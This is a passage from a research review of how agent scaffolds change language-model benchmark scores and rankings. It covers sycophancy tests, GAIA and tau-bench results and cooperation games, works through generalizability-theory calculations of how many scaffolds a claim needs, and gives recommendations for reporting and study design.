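| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
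| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce raised the average by only 0.4 points, but its effect on individual models was much larger. Opus lost more than 15 points and fell from first place to third. Llama 4 gained more than 15, the largest gain of any model, but stayed last because it had started so far behind. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 16, and the bottom four ended within 4 points of one another, which is too close to rank them with about 500 questions each. The order of the five models was the same in all three other conditions.

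The models' order also changed in the combined results for all four benchmarks. Among the five models with complete data, Llama 4 had the lowest rate of safe answers when asked directly (67.0%) but the second highest in map-reduce (67.9%), because the rates of three other models fell below its own.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Much of the drop in map-reduce comes from how the scaffold passes questions along. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. In the first step, the model reads the whole question and writes sub-questions. Separate calls to the same model answer these without seeing the original question, and a final call receives the answers, the question and its options. Gringras traced 150 runs. In 75 of them the first prompt contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts for sub-questions did. The model therefore did most of its work without seeing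 the options and then had to fit the result to them.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and reran 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in map-reduce, and 186 in map-reduce with the options restored, so it recovered 91% of its loss. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered about two thirds of their losses, and GPT-5.2 recovered 40%. Llama 4 had lost 15 safe answers and recovered none. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so part of the recovery could come from that instruction.

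Parsing failures account for some of the rest. In map-reduce, the share of Opus's multiple-choice replies that the software could not read rose from 0.3% to 5.7%, and the main analysis counts these replies as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's drop on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

The test with restored options did not include sycophancy, where the models moved in opposite directions. Gringras suggests that the content of the sub-questions may explain those results. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50% of cases, compared with 26% for Llama 4's. When they did, Opus resisted the user's opinion 19% of the time, compared with 46% otherwise. For Llama 4, the figures were 12% and 36%. This correlation may not be causal, since questions that invite such details may also be harder to answer independently. But it points to a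 general reason to expect a scaffold to affect models differently. In map-reduce, each model writes the prompts for its own later calls, so two models in the same scaffold end up answering different questions.

The form of a question can also change the order of models, even when the scaffold stays the same. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion more often than Opus in multiple-choice form (57% against 42%), but Opus resisted more often in open answers (75% against 60%). The two forms need different scoring methods, which may contribute to the reversal. The order also depends on which questions are included, since Opus was ahead of GPT-5.2 on the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions.

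### How large effects can explain 0.5% of the variance

Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The 0.5% is a share of variance, not the size of a scaffold's effect, so it is compatible with an average drop of 7 points and changes of 17 to 19 points for single models.

Each evaluation counts as 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is not. Suppose that half the answers come from a scaffold with an 80% safe rate and half from one with a 60% rate. The average is 70%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each scaffold's rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is 0.1² = 0.01. The scaffold explains 0.01/0.21, or about 5% of the variance, even though the two safe rates differ by 20 percentage points. Most of the variance comes from differences in difficulty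 between questions, which remain whichever scaffold is used.

The share is even smaller in this experiment because two of the three scaffolds hardly differed from direct answers on average. The opposite movements of Opus and Llama 4 also add almost nothing to the share, because they cancel out in the scaffold's main effect and appear only in the interaction. A statistical test of that interaction rejected the possibility that the scaffolds affect all models equally, since the chance of seeing such differences would then be less than 1 in 10⁹⁴.

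The share that scaffolds explain is better compared with the share that models explain than with zero. A rough calculation from the published rates for the five models with data on all four benchmarks puts the models' share at about 1%. By this measure, the choice among these scaffolds matters about half as much as the choice among these models.

### Scaffold effects on capability

Tests of ability show the same mixture of small and large effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold is ReAct. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, a planner writes a plan and a separate executor carries it out. The same model plays every role. The table shows the percentage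 of correct attempts at the 86 questions in Level 2, the harder of the two levels tested, with up to three attempts at each question.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |

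Opus gained 28 points from the change of scaffold, while GPT-5.5 gained at most 6. A different model came first in each column, but Sonnet was always fourth and Haiku always fifth. At this level, the most capable Claude model depended on its scaffold the most, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend on theirs less.

The changes at the top of the table are less certain than they look. The figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software defect, which affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two scaffolds with planners. If these attempts count as wrong, Opus's largest gain is 14 points and Opus comes third in every scaffold. Counting them as wrong unfairly penalises the models for the defect, but excluding them could inflate the Claude models' scores if harder questions triggered it more often. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds,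 including a full web browser in place of a search tool, so the 28 points combine the effects of tools and structure.

The two scaffolds with planners had the same tools, but moving from the team of three to the planner and executor lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Counting failed attempts as wrong reduces Haiku's drop to 20 points and doesn't change Gemini's gain, so neither the tools nor the defect can explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

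Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, also saw the ranking of models change between scaffolds. They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, which tests agents on tasks for simulated customers. The same model's score differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. However, each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

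Their second experiment shows that a scaffold can also erase the differences between models. The task was to collect records from an unreliable data source. In one scaffold, the software decided when to retry, when to fetch another page, which duplicates to remove and when to submit. All seven models submitted identical data and got perfect scores. When the models had to make these decisions themselves, four got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two others scored 0. The tie in the first scaffold is therefore not evidence that the models are alike.

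In other cases the scaffold barely affects the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three coding scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate stayed within 8 points across scaffolds, and most of the differences could have been chance. But one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, and each scaffold had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. A scaffold can therefore change behaviour a great deal, and in the same way for different models, with little effect on the score.

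### The evidence for stable rankings

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) found that the sum of a model's ability and a scaffold's ability predicts success on coding tasks well. They adapted item response theory, a method for scoring exams, and calculated the chance of success as σ(θ(m) + θ(s) − β), where θ(m) is the model's ability, θ(s) is the scaffold's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The formula has no interaction term between model and scaffold, so it implies that a better scaffold helps every model and that models rank in the same order in every scaffold.

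Under this formula, the same change in scaffold can raise success rates by different numbers of percentage points. Adding 1 to the scaffold's ability raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 90% only to 96%. Unequal gains like those of Opus and GPT-5.5 on GAIA therefore don't by themselves show that scaffolds reorder models. A change in scaffold that helps one model and hurts another is stronger evidence, because the formula cannot produce that result.

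To check the formula, Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities of 38 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, once from runs in a single scaffold and once from runs in many. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.974. When some combinations of model and scaffold were left out of the fitting, the formula predicted their results almost as well as a version fitted to all the data. The predictions did not improve when the formula allowed some models to depend more on their scaffold than others.

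The correlation overstates how stable the rankings are. The average model had run in only about three scaffolds, and the many-scaffold data included the single-scaffold runs, so the two estimates were bound to resemble each other. The models also varied so much in ability that Gemini 3.1 Pro would outscore GPT-3.5 in almost any scaffold. In a version fitted to four coding benchmarks, the models ranged from −5.0 (GPT-3.5) to 3.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), while all but one of the 72 scaffolds fell between −1.1 and 1.5.

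A high correlation is compatible with sizeable interactions. Suppose that abilities have a standard deviation of 2, and that a particular scaffold adds an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.47 to each model's ability. The correlation between abilities with and without the interaction is 2/√(2² + 0.47²), or about 0.97. But an interaction of 0.47 can raise a success rate from 50% to about 62%. In the version fitted to four benchmarks, the gaps between the top three models were 0.2 and 0.1, so interactions of this size would often change their order while barely lowering the correlation.

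*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports stable rankings across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Its aim was to save money by testing agents on fewer tasks. When the scaffolds changed, results on a subset of tasks predicted an agent's exact score on the full benchmark less accurately, but they still predicted its rank. The best subset consisted of tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved.

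Ndzomga's finding supports the idea that absolute scores are more fragile than rankings, but it is also compatible with scaffolds that reorder models. It concerns whether a subset of tasks ranks agents in the same order as the full set, where each agent is a model together with its scaffold. If a model came first in one scaffold and fifth in another, a good subset would reproduce both positions.

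The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Rankings are stable when the models differ widely or the scaffolds resemble each other, as with the first three conditions in Gringras's sycophancy test. They are less stable among models of similar ability, especially when a scaffold changes what the model reads or divides its work into parts. The GAIA results also show this pattern, with three leading models competing for first place and Haiku always coming last. Ge and colleagues warn that abilities may become less additive as developers train more models for use with specialised scaffolds.

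### How much of this applies to games?

Results from ability tests probably make scaffold effects look more uniform across models than they are in games. On a coding task, every model needs a correct solution, so a scaffold that finds errors or supplies useful information tends to help them all. In a cooperation game, more reasoning can move models in opposite directions, by giving one a reason to defect and another a reason to protect future cooperation.

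In Liu and colleagues' repeated public goods game, when models could see 80 past rounds but did not write out their reasoning, Mistral-7B always contributed and Gemma-3-12B never did. When they did write out their reasoning, both contributed about half the time, so the difference of 100 percentage points between them disappeared.

Other scaffold changes reversed the order of two models. Adding Zhu and colleagues' reflection module moved Kimi-K2 from giving less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to giving more often, although Gemini's rate with the module was uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated far more than Mistral-7B with one visible round and far less with 80. That reversal is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because each played against copies of itself.

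Sycophancy is a closer parallel to cooperation than coding is, because it is a tendency rather than an ability. Gringras's results are therefore a good reason to expect interactions between model and scaffold in games. Those interactions are unlikely to be the same size, though, because the largest effects came from a scaffold that separated questions from their answer options, and a scaffold for a simple game usually shows the model its available moves. The benchmark questions also had no partner who could respond.

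Even if a scaffold changes every model's decisions in the same way, it can change their cooperation rates by very different amounts, because models respond differently to a partner's defections. Suppose a scaffold causes every model to defect by mistake in 1% of decisions. Two copies of a model that always forgives would still cooperate 99% of the time. Two copies of a model that plays grim trigger would stop cooperating for good after the first mistake, and they would have only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 50 rounds without one.

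The size of a difference between models is thus only a rough guide to whether it will survive a change of scaffold. In Affonso's ranking, the 70-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is more likely to hold in other scaffolds than the order of the four larger Claude models, which were within 2.5 points of one another. But in games, even a large difference can disappear when the scaffold changes, as the still larger gap between Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B did.

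## How many scaffolds does a claim about a model need?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, offers a way to work out how many scaffolds are enough to support a claim about a model.

The theory comes from educational testing. A pupil's mark for one essay depends on how well the pupil writes, on the topic and on the teacher who marks it. The school wants to know how the pupil would do on average across all the topics and teachers it would accept. It can estimate that average more accurately by setting more topics or using more teachers, and the better choice depends on which causes more of the variation in marks.

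Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025) divides the work into two stages. A G study (for "generalizability") estimates how much variation comes from each source. A D study (for "decision") uses those estimates to design an efficient measurement, for example by predicting how reliable scores would be with four topics and two markers. Brennan's "universe of generalization" is the set of conditions that a conclusion should cover, which for a claim about a model is a population of scaffolds.

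### From scores to reliability

As before, the score of model m in scaffold s is the grand mean (the overall average) plus the two main effects and the interaction:

X(m,s) = μ + a(m) + b(s) + e(m,s)

The interaction term, now written e(m,s), also includes chance error, because one score per model in each scaffold is not enough to separate the two. V(model), V(scaffold) and V(interaction) are the variances of a(m), b(s) and e(m,s).

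Suppose that every model plays in the same n scaffolds, drawn at random from the population, and that a researcher averages each model's n scores. Only the interaction term can affect the ranking, and averaging over n scaffolds divides its variance by n. This gives the generalizability coefficient for rankings:

ranking reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/n]

The coefficient is the share of the variance in the observed averages that reflects lasting differences between models. It is also roughly the expected correlation between these averages and those from a new sample of n scaffolds.

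A claim such as "this model cooperates 70% of the time" concerns the score itself. A sample that happened to contain unusually cooperative scaffolds would raise every model's score, so the scaffolds' main effects now count as error:

absolute reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(scaffold)/n + V(interaction)/n]

Rearranging the formula for rankings gives the number of scaffolds needed to reach a reliability of R:

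n ≥ R/(1 − R) × V(interaction)/V(model)

The number therefore depends on how different the models are, as well as on how much the scaffolds disagree about them.

### A worked example

The table shows how often, in percent, seven models contributed in Liu and colleagues' public goods game when they reasoned before each move and could see the last 2, 10 or 80 rounds. Each history length is a different scaffold setting.

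| Model | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 34.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Average | 78.5 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 64.0 |

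The calculation starts with three mean squares, which measure the variation between models, between settings and in what remains.

1. **Models.** The squared differences between the seven model averages and the grand mean of 64.0 add up to 5,056. Multiplying by the 3 settings and dividing by 6 (one less than the number of models) gives 2,528.
2. **Settings.** The three setting averages differ from the grand mean by 14.5, −1.3 and −13.1, and the squares add up to 383.6. Multiplying by the 7 models and dividing by 2 gives 1,342.
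3. **Remainder.** With no interaction or error, each score would equal the model's average plus the setting's difference from the grand mean. For GPT-OSS-120B at 2 rounds, that is 34.2 + 14.5, or about 48.6 before rounding. The actual score was 75.4, which leaves 26.8. The squares of all 21 remainders add up to 2,089, and dividing by 12 (6 × 2) gives 174.

The remainder's mean square is the estimate of V(interaction). Interaction and error also spread out the model and setting averages, so their share has to be subtracted:

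- V(model) = (2,528 − 174)/3 ≈ 785
- V(setting) = (1,342 − 174)/7 ≈ 167
- V(interaction) ≈ 174

Ranking reliability is 785/(785 + 174), or about 0.82, with one setting and 785/(785 + 58), or about 0.93, with three. Absolute reliability is lower, at 0.70 with one setting and 0.87 with three.

Even with a reliability of 0.82, estimates for individual models can still be far off. A score from one setting estimates a model's average across such settings with a standard error of √(167 + 174), or about 18 points. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 75.4% at 2 rounds, which is 41 points above its average over the three lengths.

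Differences between models are uncertain too. The gap between two models in one shared setting has a standard error of √(2 × 174), or about 19 points, so a gap of 20 points is barely more than one standard error. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-4-Scout and Mistral-7B differ by less than that, and they rank in a different order at each length. The high coefficient comes mostly from the large gap between the two models that almost always contribute and the two GPT-OSS models.

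The figures 0.82 and 0.93 illustrate the method, but they do not show how reliable these rankings would be across scaffolds in general. The formulas assume a random sample of scaffolds, whereas 2, 10 and 80 are chosen values of a single feature. All three settings have the same instructions and the same required reasoning, and none provides tools. Varying those features too could produce a much larger interaction.

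### Why more data cannot replace more scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to tests of ability, using data from 22 agent benchmarks. The results below cover the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a Princeton University research group, and include 29,923 attempts at single tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The coefficients describe how reliably each benchmark ranks models and complete systems.

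| Benchmark and type of task | Number of tasks | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
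| SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing software) | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The same data rank systems very reliably (0.935 to 0.994) but models much less reliably (0.148 to 0.841). The only error in a ranking of systems comes from variation between tasks, and a benchmark with dozens of tasks averages most of it out. A ranking of models also has error from models that happen to fit one scaffold well, which adding tasks does not remove.

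This explains why the number of tasks matters so little here. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the lowest reliability for models, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and the highest. With T tasks and n scaffolds, the formula for ranking models becomes:

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/n + V(rest)/(T × n)]

As T grows, the two terms that contain it shrink towards zero. The term for the model-by-scaffold interaction does not contain T, so it stays the same, and reliability cannot rise above this ceiling:

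V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/n]

Only more scaffolds can raise the ceiling on reliability. On τ-bench Airline, unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.572 to 0.669. This gain of 0.097 is the largest among the nine benchmarks, and four of them would gain less than 0.01.

In games, repeated runs serve the same purpose as extra tasks. Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times, and differences between those runs account for only about 7% to 10% of the 174 in the worked example. The rest is interaction, so even an unlimited number of runs would raise ranking reliability with one setting from 0.82 to only about 0.83. Likewise, the 826,990 decisions behind Affonso's strategic personalities give a very precise measure of play in one kind of scaffold but almost no information about play in others.

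A large sample can even be misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated evaluations that ignored variation from the choice of prompt and of the model that grades the answers. As the number of test items grew, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often, because the intervals narrowed while the error from those choices stayed the same size.

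Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Switching scaffolds often changed which tasks a model solved without making it better overall. The pooled data gave an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model.

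The published coefficients for models are close to the figures for agreement between two scaffolds. The formulas imply this for n = 1, so the coefficients appear to describe tests in a single scaffold. If they do, a ceiling of 0.75 would require 2 scaffolds for τ-bench Airline, 7 for GAIA and 17 for Online Mind2Web.

Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, the reliability of absolute scores stayed near zero no matter how many tasks the researchers assumed. Claims that a model exceeds a fixed threshold therefore need more evidence than claims that it beats another model.

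Besides adding scaffolds, researchers can test models on more kinds of tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability for models from about 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages specific to one benchmark average out. For the same reason, a claim that a model is cooperative in general needs evidence from several games. For example, Llama-3.3-70B rarely cooperates in the trust game when it reasons over a long history, and researchers would not have found this by testing it only in the public goods game, however many scaffolds they used.

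The study measures success at tasks, so its figures cannot be applied to cooperation, but the argument for the ceiling still holds there because it follows from the formula regardless of what the scores measure.

### Which scaffolds should a study sample?

A reliability coefficient is meaningful only for a specified set of scaffolds. The worked example shows how much the choice of set matters. Liu and colleagues also ran the public goods game without written reasoning. The table compares the three settings with reasoning to a set of six, which adds the same three history lengths without reasoning.

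| | Three settings, all with reasoning | Six settings, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| V(model) | 785 | 830 |
| V(setting) | 167 | 50 |
| V(interaction) | 174 | 494 |
| Ranking reliability with one setting | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Settings needed for a ranking reliability of 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Settings needed for an absolute reliability of 0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Settings needed to estimate a model's average with a standard error of 5 points | 14 | 22 |

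Both columns cover the same models and game, but the interaction nearly triples, partly because written reasoning made Gemma-3-12B contribute more and Mistral-7B less. Ranking these models reliably takes two settings if the claim covers only scaffolds that ask for reasoning, and six if it also covers scaffolds that don't. Estimating a single model's cooperation rate to within a few points takes far more settings in either case.

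One natural population is the scaffolds in use, because users will judge a claim that a model cooperates with other people's agents by the products they encounter. But many commercial scaffolds are private, and companies change them often. Some suit only the model they were built for, so testing every model in them would be artificial. The researcher must also decide whether a scaffold with millions of users should count for more than one with a hundred.

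Published scaffolds are easier to obtain, and other researchers can repeat the tests. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that developers often build scaffolds together with the benchmarks that use them. Most of the nine benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The scaffolds in each pair are chosen to contrast, so they may differ more than two drawn at random. In research on games, scaffolds may instead be too similar, because researchers adapt one another's prompts, as Affonso did. Testing models with similar scaffolds will make them look more consistent than they are.

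A researcher can also generate scaffolds by listing the features that might matter (such as history length, form of memory, reasoning, tools and wording) and drawing combinations at random. This method comes closest to the random sample that the formulas assume, and every model can play in every scaffold. But the result depends on the list, which may allow combinations that nobody would use or leave out a feature that changes play.

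Paraphrased prompts are the easiest variants to generate, but they can give false reassurance. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared prompts that ended with "Now make your decision" and "Please make your decision now". The change had no credible effect on how close the players came to an efficient outcome, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The estimated difference was 0.007 (95% interval 0 to 0.014). A study that sampled only such variants would find almost no scaffold variance because it omitted the features that cause it.

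*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) samples more broadly. It treats three families of prompts (a basic one, one that asks for chain of thought and one that imitates document retrieval) as a sample of all commonly used prompting strategies. The families differ in ways that could matter, but there are only three, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that they represent the rest.

Messing counts different harnesses as variants of a prompt, and treats variants as a random sample only if they all measure the same thing. To ensure this, he requires them to share the task, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. Under these rules, the six settings above would not form one population, because only half of them ask for reasoning.

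Generalizability theory handles such cases by treating some features as fixed. Researchers average over the random features they sample but report separate results for each value of a fixed feature. In the public goods data, treating reasoning as fixed raises the reliability of a ranking based on one setting from 0.63 to 0.82 among settings with reasoning and 0.88 among those without. The data therefore support two fairly reliable rankings better than one general ranking.

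But fixing features also narrows the claim. If a study fixes the reasoning, the tools and the answer format, its results support claims only about scaffolds that share those features, however high the coefficient is. Messing's requirement makes sense when the differences between variants are a nuisance, such as when a company wants a stable safety score. Someone who claims that a model is cooperative in any scaffold has to include variants with those differences in the population, even though the differences lower the coefficient.

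Messing recommends a small pilot study over the factors that vary in use, to find out which ones matter before spending the main budget. In his own applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. In a test of safety ratings, for example, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Adding a second grading model there would have been more useful than testing ten paraphrases of the prompt. In games, the evidence on memory and reasoning suggests starting with those two features.

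### How uncertain are the estimates?

A D study relies on estimated variances, and a few models in a few scaffolds give poor estimates. In the worked example, a standard 95% interval for ranking reliability runs from 0.49 to 0.96 with one setting and from 0.74 to 0.99 with three. These intervals are optimistic because they assume normally distributed effects, and two of the seven models are at or near the 100% limit.

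The setting variance of 167 is even less certain, because it comes from only three averages. Its approximate 95% interval runs from about 27 to above 2,500, the largest variance that percentages can have. The data therefore put almost no upper limit on how much the choice of setting shifts all models together, and the standard error of 18 points for a single score is only a rough estimate.

Published coefficients have the same weakness. Gringras obtained a coefficient of 0.251 from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which covers almost everything from a useless ranking to a very good one. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. Their estimate of 0.151 for agreement between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web has an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the figure of 17 scaffolds is only a rough guide.

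A single model can also determine the result. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, the main effect of payoff scale came from one of the five models, xAI's Grok 4.20. Without Grok, the main effect explained only 0.9% of the variance and was no longer statistically significant, because the other four models' reactions largely cancelled each other out. The interaction was a more dependable finding and explained several times as much variance as the main effect.

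The choice of models affects reliability even when the estimates are precise. In the worked example, the reliability of ranking models with one setting falls from 0.82 to 0.73 without the two models that almost always contributed, because the remaining five are more alike. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about leading models, whose abilities are now so close that even a well-designed benchmark can fail to separate them. A reliability coefficient from a mix of strong and weak models therefore does not show how reliable a ranking of the top few would be with the same scaffolds.

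Researchers can partly make up for missing scaffolds by combining data across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks to separate each language model's lasting advantage from the effects of its scaffolds and tasks. The resulting ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average scores. The correlation was higher on all four, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

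This method works only if the data overlap. Nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark, and one scaffold appears on eight benchmarks. If each laboratory tested only its own models in its own scaffold, no statistical adjustment could separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, however many laboratories took part. Testing ten models in the same five scaffolds therefore gives much better evidence than testing fifty models, each in a different scaffold.

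## What should a study control and report?

A study of cooperation should first state whether its claim is about a system, a model or a ranking of models, because each needs different data. Researchers can support a claim about a system by testing a single scaffold, as long as it is the one people will use. For a claim about a model, they need to test it in enough scaffolds to reach the reliability they want. To claim that one model cooperates more than another, they have to run both in the same scaffolds and report whether the ranking changes between scaffolds.

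*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that comparisons include at least two models, each tested in the same two scaffolds, with the same tasks, settings and stopping rules. This is the smallest design that can show the models' ranking reversing between scaffolds. In the paper's experiment, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 repaired software in three scaffolds, and the ranking of two models reversed between two scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. But three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts. A count of reversals therefore means little unless the study also reports the size and uncertainty of each gap.

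In the same experiment, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The researchers had picked models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that differed by design, so a high ratio was likely from the start.

### Check that the model understands the game

A model that misreads the payoffs can look selfish or generous by accident. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently tried to make its penalties as large as possible.

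Researchers can look for such errors by asking the model questions about the prompt. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), three of four models always gave the right payoff for a given pair of moves, while the Llama model was right 82% of the time. When asked how often a player had chosen a certain action, the models were right between 68% and 97% of the time. A model can therefore give the payoffs correctly and still be unable to follow a strategy that depends on its partner's overall record. Researchers should ask these questions in every scaffold, since a long history may cause mistakes that a short one does not. They should also ask them in separate calls, so that the questions don't become part of the game prompt.

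Correct answers do not show that a model uses the payoffs when it plays. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compared the same games told as a business meeting and as a conversation between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0% in the business story to 99% in the friends story, while GPT-3.5's rose only from 9% to 32%. But in a game where cooperating is better whatever the other player does, GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of trials in the business story and 43% in the friends story. Its play changed less between stories partly because it responded so little to the payoffs. The rates are approximate because the researchers read them off an earlier study's charts, and the models are old. A new study can check for this by adding one game in which cooperating is better for both players and another in which it is worse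 for both.

Researchers can also get their own payoffs wrong. In one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, both players received a message promising a point for an accurate prediction, but only one of them could earn it. For another game, the first version of their paper gave an equilibrium based on payoffs that differed from those in the software. Comparing the payoffs in the prompt, the code and the analysis before any model plays would catch both mistakes.

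### Count failures separately from defections

An unusable reply can be a refusal, a formatting mistake, an answer cut off by the length limit or an error in the provider's service. Only some of these are evidence about the model. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), the parser could not read many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies because the model had declined to judge a person as good or bad from so little information. Recording these replies as formatting errors would hide the refusals, which are part of the model's behaviour.

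A study can also mistake a service error for a decision. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, measured how often agents decline to answer when somebody challenges a forum post. They sent requests to Claude too quickly, and the service returned errors, which their software recorded as decisions not to respond. The apparent error rate in two communities was 82%, but it fell below 2% when they sent only one or two requests at a time.

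*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model again until it gives a valid answer. Retrying keeps the game going but can bias the result. Suppose a model leans towards cooperation half the time and defection half the time, but half of its defecting replies are unreadable because it adds an explanation. The valid replies then contain two cooperative moves for every defection, so a study would report 67% cooperation instead of 50%.

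A safer rule is to allow a fixed number of retries, count them, and end the game if the last one fails. Researchers can then calculate the result twice, once counting the missing moves as cooperation and once as defection. To do this, they must keep the original replies. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* kept the number of attempts for only one model, so nobody can count the other models' failures. Pechon-Elkins and Chun published their transcripts and marked each move as valid or invalid. In a game where two players try to say the same word, the parser had produced 35.7% of the recorded moves.

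### Fix the opponents

When two copies of a model play each other, a small change in the scaffold can have a large effect, because each copy reacts to the other's changed moves. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by describing the same strategic persona in a plain format and in a more descriptive one. In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one, a fall of 75 percentage points. Against four fixed opponents, the format changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points.

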